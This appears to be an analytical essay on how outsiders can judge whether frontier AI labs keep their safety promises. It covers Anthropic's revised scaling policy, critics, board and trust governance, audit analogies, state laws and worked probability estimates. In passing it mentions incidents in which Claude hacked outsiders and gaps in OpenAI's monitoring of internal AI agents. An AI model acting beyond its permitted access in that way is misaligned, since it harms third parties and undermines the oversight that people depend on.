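In September 2023 Anthropic became the first lab to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In this framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop the required safeguards. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

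Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that the company no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. It still promises to delay if it is ahead of its competitors and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead.

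The new policy also adds regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. It requires senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some major decisions. But according to a follow-up essay, also called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy depends mainly on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

*Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had spoken publicly about the commercial strain only about a week before the policy change. That suggests commercial pressure contributed to the change. But at least one employee who defended the change denied that cost was the reason. He objected to the old policy because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes in the situation the company now faced.

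Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, cautiously supported the change. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they argue that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. They also worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven companies had copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, so they may copy this change too.

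Some readers had doubted for years that Anthropic would ever pause for long. They noticed that the policy's original wording left the company room to avoid doing so, and thought it had given the AI safety community a misleading impression. They saw the revised policy as a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do, but also as a sign that people had trusted the earlier version too much.

### The case against Anthropic

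Mikhail Samin, who runs a small institute on AI governance and safety, published the most detailed case against Anthropic in November 2025, before the framework change. He argues that the company is untrustworthy because its leaders have repeatedly given people reassuring impressions and then acted differently. Besides the dispute about the frontier, he lists earlier revisions of the safety framework in which Anthropic dropped commitments without clearly saying so. One dropped commitment was to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current level.

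He also says that Anthropic worked to weaken laws that people might have expected it to support. In 2024, for example, it objected to a part of California's bill SB 1047 that would have let the state act against a lab before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

Samin asks Anthropic's employees how likely all of this would be if their leaders cared more about winning the race than about avoiding catastrophe and had to hide that from their staff. This amounts to asking for a likelihood ratio, but he chose the facts to support his case. Employees would also need to consider when Anthropic kept a promise that required a sacrifice, and how often other companies do the things on his list.

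Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar objection. He advised readers to use Samin's essay as a collection of links and ignore most of the interpretation. He argued that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard of comparison, such as other labs or companies in general. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. Samin replied that a simple verdict can be accurate, and asked critics to identify any specific claim that was unfair.

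A year later Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, critics had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

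More than 1,000 people signed within a week, among them Nobel laureates, several of the world's best mathematicians, and campaigners who want AI development to stop. A signatory's eminence in another field deserves no more weight here than that of the statesmen who vouched for Theranos. Some signatories do know the industry, including Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, but others run AI companies.

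The statement's accusations matter more than who signed it, and some are stronger than others. Samin's examples give some support to the charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges, but the company openly announced and explained the largest change. The organisers could have been more open about their own role. The Center for AI Safety said in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but it reported in its newsletter that it had led the effort.

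Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company built it. If he is right, even a lab that kept all its promises would be unsafe.

### Amodei's reply and what it cost Anthropic

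Amodei had answered many of these criticisms a month earlier, in his reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. They included its deals for computing power, its new safety framework, its work on custom chips, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company.

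The rest were about candour and influence. Anthropic had told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, but later backed away from that explanation. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". And it had privately shared a draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws and, in Calvin's view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

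Amodei defended the company's pace as ordinary business and said the changes to its frameworks gave it necessary flexibility. He accepted responsibility for the letter to Congress, the remark and the draft bill, and agreed Anthropic could have handled them better. More broadly, he argued that a company must be at the frontier to pull the industry towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

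Keeping Mythos back is probably the most relevant sign of caution among the nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. One critic of the new safety framework had argued that Anthropic would promptly abandon any precaution that delayed a model by months, and this delay is evidence against that. It would be weaker evidence of caution if the company had lacked the computing power to serve more customers anyway, or had feared lawsuits.

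Anthropic's strict limits on biological questions are also a fairly good signal, because they continually put the company at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei says that biologists joke about them and that competitors use them as a selling point. A lab that cared only about revenue would be tempted to loosen them.

The most visibly expensive decision was Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Few companies would provoke such a powerful customer for show, so the refusal is evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to restrict how people use its models. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would stop building a model it might not be able to control.

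Other items are weaker evidence. Supporting limits on chip exports to China fits Amodei's beliefs but also holds back Anthropic's competitors, whereas Anthropic directly loses customers by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. California's safety law SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, largely requires practices the company had already adopted, although supporting any AI regulation carried political risks at the time. Writing a policy essay required less sacrifice from Amodei than the company makes by publishing detailed reports on its models, which critics can use against it. Anthropic is also giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which is a real sacrifice by its shareholders but has little to do with whether its models are safe.

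The chips and computing power on Calvin's list barely distinguish a careful lab from a careless one, because any lab trying to stay at the frontier would buy them. They are evidence only that Anthropic is racing. The draft bill is more informative because the public saw it only after a leak. A company chooses its public sacrifices partly for the people watching, so what it proposes to legislators in private is closer to what it wants. The letter to Congress also matters, because officials can't oversee a lab that plays down its failures to them.

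In another apparent sacrifice, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the main training phase of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 extra engineers to safety work (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). OpenAI said within hours that it had taken a similar step. The delay was at least a change of direction for Anthropic. Early in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had covered a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

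Journalists disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases. Anyone checking later whether the company kept its word would need to know which it was. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors apparently either didn't think the delay would cost the company much or thought its other effects would make up for the cost. Either way, the delay is a weaker signal than one that had hurt the company.

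Anthropic also kept one recent promise quickly. In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators would get permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Within about two months, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work with access similar to an employee's.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This unusually clear promise came after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on a military project to analyse drone footage.

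In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses that it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

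Hassabis opposed military uses of DeepMind's work when he sold the company to Google in 2014, and he may have been sincere both then and in 2025. Someone who met him in 2014 and judged him sincere would still have been wrong to conclude that the restriction would last. The explanation he gave with Manyika could also justify abandoning many other limits, since the competition they describe could make almost any restraint look like a disadvantage.

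### Bad faith, pressure or learning

A lab that drops a promise may never have meant to keep it, may have given in to pressure, or may have learned that the promise was a mistake. These explanations can overlap, but they predict different evidence.

If leaders acted in bad faith, private records from the time of the promise should show that they doubted it or made no plans to keep it. Brockman's journal is evidence of this kind, though a single entry can't settle what he and the other founders intended. OpenAI's internal budgets from 2023 would be more useful for judging its promise to the safety team, because a company that meant to give the team a fifth of its computing power would presumably have set some aside.

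If pressure was the cause, we would expect the lab to drop the promise around the time that keeping it starts to hurt the lab, and its leaders to still say that everyone ought to follow the old rule. Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's change and Google's comments about competition both fit this pattern well.

If a lab changes a promise because it has learned something, it should be able to say what it learned, and people who don't profit from the change should find the reason convincing. GovAI's cautious support counts a little in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI never named a discovery that explained why its safety team needed less computing power than it had promised.

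The direction of a lab's revisions is also evidence of why it revises its rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab which revises its rules only when it learns something is equally likely to tighten or loosen them each time, while a lab under pressure loosens them 90 percent of the time. Five loosenings in a row would then have a 3 percent chance at the first lab and a 59 percent chance at the second, a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favour of pressure. But the first rules in a new field may be too strict in places, so a lab that is learning might loosen them 70 percent of the time, which would lower the ratio to about 3.5. The calculation works only if someone has listed every revision, including the stricter ones that critics tend to leave out.

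A dangerous model would be just as dangerous whether its makers dropped a safety limit in bad faith or reluctantly gave way to competition. The reason matters more for deciding what would help. Better rules won't do much about bad faith unless someone can inspect the company and punish it. But a lab that gave way to competition should welcome a law that imposes the old limit on all its competitors.

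Anthropic's conduct on this point is mixed. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous ones. In November he went further and proposed legal limits on how quickly AI systems could improve themselves. But the leaked bill, which came between those two essays, appeared to make blocking a model very difficult. The wording of the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

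## What governance, audits and incentives show about a lab

A trust that has never publicly overruled a lab's managers, or an auditor who has found nothing wrong, is reassuring only if they would have responded to a real problem. In the lie-detection experiments, judges believed 53 percent of false statements, so an honest manner was very weak evidence of honesty. The equivalent figure for a structural check is how often it gives a clean result when something is wrong. Researchers have measured this for a few kinds of check outside AI, and some missed problems more often than the judges missed lies.

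### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. On paper, that depends on seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects four of them and shareholders elect the other three. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, so they can fill those three seats without anyone else's support. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

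Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists their holders: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

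None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI alignment, although one of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading researcher in the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

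All seven directors must balance profit against the public good. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that nothing specifies how to strike this balance. A director could put either safety or profit first and still comply with the law.

Writing before the listing, Fried and Reiter also found that the trust could not veto major transactions and was entitled only to five days' notice of some of them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but it could apparently do so only through the directors it elects.

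### Whether the trust has used its power

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's legal designers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time, but didn't say how large it was.

Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that the trust might lose its powers as soon as it displeased investors. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least the percentages of stockholder votes needed to change it, and to announce any changes. Failing that, an auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion.

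One reader objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a US president still has power even though Congress can override a veto. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms because investors would worry about a repeat of the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence, which it would hardly do if it wanted to hide that independence. A third reader thought outsiders should expect most governance structures to be mediocre until they see good evidence otherwise, even if such evidence is hard for an honest company to provide.

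The trust's record of appointments gives some evidence about its practical power. Fried and Reiter read the charter as giving the trust the right to elect a majority of the board in May 2027 or when Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised more than twice that in a single round in September 2025. But it did not announce that the trust's appointees were a majority until April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

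It was unclear who those appointees were. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, as one of the trust's four directors that spring. If they are right, the outside trustees' majority depended on one of the company's top executives. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) lists her in October as a director elected by ordinary shareholders, and infers by elimination that the trust must have appointed someone else.

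The trust's appointees lost their majority on 22 May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, left the board, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. His seat was still vacant in early October, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the casting vote in a tie, as loops explains, so for more than four months he could have won a vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three. loops urged the trust to fill the seat and asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

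Anthropic disclosed much more about its governance when it filed to go public later that month. But no one seems to have identified a decision that the trust reversed. This is only weak evidence that the trust is ineffective, because trustees could persuade managers in private or agree with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong trust had a 20 percent chance of clashing publicly with managers by now, and a weak one had a 5 percent chance. The chance of seeing no clash would then be 80 percent with a strong trust and 95 percent with a weak one, so the absence of a clash should hardly change anyone's mind.

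The trustees could give outsiders more evidence in the closing commentary they contribute to the annual *Public Benefit Report*, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress. If they criticised a specific decision there and the company then changed course, that would be a much better sign of their influence than another distinguished appointment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the whole arrangement, so such evidence may come soon.

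### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust. Since the October 2025 restructuring, it has appointed every director of the company. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who insisted on these terms, could intervene if the foundation neglected them.

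In practice, the people using these powers are mostly checking themselves. When the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. That one director chairs the safety committee, as the attorneys general require. Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that Altman had selected the current board. The foundation also holds shares in the company, so a long delay to an important model could leave the foundation with less money for charity.

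Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians override profit-seeking investors for the sake of a mission. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and a fall of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value followed. In 2022, against the board's decision, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

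The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman also ended with most of the directors gone and Altman back in charge. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can do too much as well as too little. They think Anthropic's failsafe makes a similar disaster less likely, because trustees who fear removal will be careful. The same fear could make the trustees too timid to stop a dangerous model, and Fried accepts that Anthropic's arrangement is untested. Three companies are also very few to generalise from, and Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

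### Whether good governance on paper predicts trouble

Investors have long paid for ratings of how well companies govern themselves. In 2010 Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker published a test of whether companies rated higher by four such ratings firms later had fewer corrections to their accounts, fewer shareholder lawsuits and better financial results. Ratings from three of the firms predicted these outcomes poorly or not at all. The fourth firm's ratings, which relied heavily on signs of aggressive accounting, did somewhat better. The four firms also barely agreed on which companies were well governed.

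A year before Enron collapsed, *Chief Executive* magazine named the company's board one of the five best in America. The board had experienced, mostly independent directors and the usual committees, but a well-run company might have had the same.

Governance that suits shareholders can make a company more dangerous to others. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found in 2012 that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the financial crisis. Those boards may have encouraged risks that looked profitable before the crisis. So an outsider who reads that a lab has an excellent board should check whether the raters judged it on safety or on how well it serves shareholders.

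These studies tested general features of governance, such as how many directors were independent, so they don't show that every specific governance power is useless. The rating based on accounting did relatively well, which suggests that raters learn more from signs of what a company is doing than from the design of its board.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client, and the going rate was often too low to cover proper measurements.

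Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would help. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

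- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of the factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent technicians who measured the same pollutant found that 59 percent did.

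Auditors passed 93 percent of factories, but only 41 percent deserved it. Even if every clean factory passed, auditors must also have passed about 88 percent of the dirty ones (52 of the 59 in every 100 factories). A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.14 at most in favour of a factory being clean, almost the same as for an honest manner in the lie-detection experiments. A pass was very weak evidence even though the auditors had instruments, legal duties and access to the chimney.

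Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. If that improvement applied equally to particulates, the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise to nearly 6. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mostly through reductions by the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them but still reported falsely when the factory paid them. Knowing who paid an auditor would therefore have been much more useful for judging a report than knowing the auditor's character.

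The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would behave dangerously in circumstances nobody has tried, so even honest auditors at a frontier lab could miss the most important problem.

More checking is not enough if those who fail face no penalty. In a companion experiment that the same four economists published in 2018, the Gujarat regulator more than doubled its inspections of some factories, but average pollution hardly changed. The extra inspections mostly found moderate violations, and the regulator generally reserved severe penalties for extreme ones.

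### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in Philippine bank accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The regulators who investigated Madoff made a similar mistake when they accepted his own records of his trades.

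Germany's financial regulator did no better. After the *Financial Times* published fraud allegations in 2019, the regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. In 2023 Germany's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

Famous cases can't show how often audits fail or how often eminent endorsers, like those of Theranos, are wrong. In 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined a broader sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Auditors had brought about 10 percent of them to light, and employees about 17 percent. Audits may also prevent some frauds, which wouldn't appear in this count. Still, a lab's staff may be more useful for reporting specific problems, if they can do so safely, than for making a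 good impression on visitors.

### What outside reviewers of labs can see

For most of the industry's history, outside reviewers could only send questions to a finished model and study its answers, sometimes for only a few days before release. Such testing can show what a model is able to do, but it reveals very little about how a lab uses the model internally or whether staff follow the lab's safety rules.

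Some reviewers now see much more. METR's evaluators, for example, have had employee-like access at Anthropic. In October 2026, METR publicly reported gaps that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewers who publish findings that a lab might dislike are more believable when they approve of something.

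Unlike Gujarat's old auditors, METR doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models. But reviewers still largely depend on labs for access. A lab could respond to a harsh report by being less helpful next time, and a reviewer who expects this might soften the report without being dishonest.

### What state laws require

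Three American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing the catastrophic risks.

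New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, but will have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic raised about 81,000 times that amount in its public offering, so a large lab is unlikely to worry about the fine itself, though it might worry about the publicity or a later lawsuit.

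Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Gujarat's old auditors were also independent companies, so requiring independence isn't much reassurance by itself. Anyone assessing the Illinois audits will need to know who selects the auditors, whether a lab can replace an auditor that criticises it, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the auditors' tests.

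A disclosure law can also improve other evidence. If a lab publishes a specific rule and must report serious incidents, an outsider can check the reports against the rule. But a lab can comply fully by publishing a weak framework and following it, much as the 737 MAX met the regulations of its day.

### Whether incentives overwhelm good intentions

Some people think it hardly matters who sits on a lab's board, because a lab can stay at the frontier only if it can buy enormous amounts of computing power. The investors and technology companies that provide the money and chips want a return, and will prefer a lab that releases its models to one that might hold them back for the good of humanity. They conclude that each lab must seek profit almost as hard as its least cautious rival or fall behind, however sincere its staff are.

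Anthropic's finances show how large these pressures can be. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from selling shares, so it can easily pay the commitments due that year, but it will need to keep growing to pay the rest. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

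Suppliers may have leverage even when their shares carry no votes. Zinner explains that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on certain financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

The argument is too strong if it implies that labs can never give up profit. Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for certain purposes and its delay in releasing Mythos both appear to have cost it money. The founders also control the shareholder vote, so disappointed investors can't simply replace them. Those investors can sell their shares, and would probably pay less for new ones, but the founders still have some room to forgo profit.

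Staff can also push back. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety and could easily find work elsewhere. A lab that behaved recklessly might lose them. But this leverage only helps if staff use it for safety. OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back Altman. Google's employees won the weapons pledge in 2018, but it lasted less than seven years. Fried and Reiter cite legal scholars who argue that employees paid in shares will come to care more about profit than about the mission.

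Customers also put pressure on labs. A hospital or a bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data, so some safety work pays for itself. But customers have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A bank may care very little whether a model that handles its accounts correctly could also help someone build a biological weapon.

Liability could in principle make labs care about harm to strangers, because courts could make them pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that this works poorly when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. A lab worth $1.5 trillion that caused $15 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters, because an insurer would want to inspect the lab before setting a price, but no court could compensate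 anyone after human extinction.

Every frontier lab is under pressure to make a profit. This gives outsiders a reason to start with less confidence in all of them, but it is little help in judging which is safest. Differences in incentives can still help with comparisons. For example, Google can pay for a delay out of its advertising income, whereas a lab with huge debts and no other business might not be able to. Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one or two labs may achieve little if competitors take the profitable opportunities those labs give up.

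### Independent safety ratings

The best-known ratings of AI labs come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, researchers gathered evidence on 35 indicators, mainly from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D in "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

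SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, using standards adapted from other dangerous industries. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Both organisations rated Anthropic highest, but they relied on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inspections would be.

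Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that the two ratings didn't account for all its safety work. This is a fair complaint about any rating based mainly on published information, because a lab can raise its grade by publishing more documents without making its models any safer, and a careful but secretive lab will look worse than it is. However, outsiders can't give a lab credit for safety work they can't see.

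The overall grades also combine very different things, so a company could raise its average by reducing everyday harms from its chatbot while making no progress on controlling more powerful systems. For someone worried about catastrophe, the grades for the relevant areas are much more useful than the average. Nobody has yet shown that better grades predict fewer serious incidents, so these ratings face the same doubt as the governance ratings that investors used to buy. They are probably most useful as an index of specific claims that a reader can check.

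### When a structural fact is strong evidence

A check on a lab is most useful when the people doing it don't depend on the lab, have the access they need, and publish their findings even when the lab fails the check. Someone must also be able to penalize the lab for failing.

Suppose an outside reviewer would find a serious fault at 60 percent of unsafe labs and would wrongly report one at 5 percent of safe labs. A clean report is then about 2.4 times as likely for a safe lab as for an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.4), while a report of a serious fault is 12 times as likely for an unsafe lab as for a safe one (0.6 / 0.05). Even a good reviewer's report is therefore much stronger evidence when it finds a serious fault than when it finds none.

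Suppose the lab can hire three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the most favourable report. At least one reviewer would miss the fault at 78 percent of unsafe labs, and nearly every safe lab would get at least one clean report. The ratio for a published clean report falls from 2.4 to about 1.3. The reviewers are as honest and skilful as before, but the lab now chooses which report the public sees.

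Most checks on frontier labs have only some of these strengths. METR's evaluators can see a great deal and publish criticism, but they can't stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee can stop one, but most of the foundation's directors also run the company the committee is supposed to restrain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't depend on OpenAI and could penalize it for breaking its commitments, but they would need technical help to judge a model. An inspection would be much stronger evidence if evaluators with METR's access reported to officials who could delay a release, and if the lab couldn't choose the evaluators or keep their findings from the public.

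## Combining impressions with structural evidence

An official who has toured a frontier lab and read an outside audit of it needs a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A numerical example shows roughly how much each should count. One ratio in the example comes from the lie-detection experiments. The other figures are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

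### A worked estimate

Suppose the official thinks a lab has a 50 percent chance of being safe if its leaders are sincere and a 20 percent chance if they aren't. The official is 70 percent confident that they are sincere. The overall chance that the lab is safe is then:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

The official meets the leaders, and they seem honest. Based on the lie-detection experiments, that impression has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. The official's confidence in their sincerity therefore rises to about 73 percent, and the chance that the lab is safe rises from 41 percent to about 42 percent. Even if the official were certain that the leaders were sincere, the chance that the lab is safe would be only 50 percent, because half of the labs with sincere leaders in this example are unsafe.

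Suppose the lab passes a demanding audit, which 80 percent of safe labs and 40 percent of unsafe ones would pass. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a pass raises the chance that the lab is safe from 41 percent to about 58 percent, a larger increase than certainty about the leaders could produce. Passing a lenient audit, which 95 percent of safe labs and 85 percent of unsafe ones would pass, raises the chance from 41 percent to about 44 percent. An official who had both the good meeting and the pass on the demanding audit should put the chance at about 59 percent.

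The example assumes that a visitor who meets the leaders gains evidence about safety only by judging how sincere they are. That is often too strict. A visitor who knows the field may notice that the head of safety understands a hard problem unusually well, or may hear a useful fact about how the lab tests its models. Such observations should have their own likelihood ratios, which could be much higher than 1.15.

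The ranking also depends on the starting figures. The table gives the chance that the lab is safe after each kind of evidence, for three sets of illustrative assumptions.

| Assumptions | Before | Honest-seeming meeting | Lenient audit | Demanding audit | Certainty of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 41% | 42% | 44% | 58% | 50% |
| Only 30% confident of sincerity at first | 29% | 30% | 31% | 45% | 50% |
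| Safe 80% of the time if sincere, 10% if not | 59% | 61% | 62% | 74% | 80% |

Certainty that the leaders are sincere is worth more than the demanding audit if the official initially distrusted them, or if sincerity makes a much bigger difference to safety. But the ordinary meeting is worth the least in every row. Under the bottom row's assumptions, evidence of sincerity would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 to match the demanding audit. The official might get evidence that strong by working beside the leaders for ten years, but not by spending an afternoon with them.

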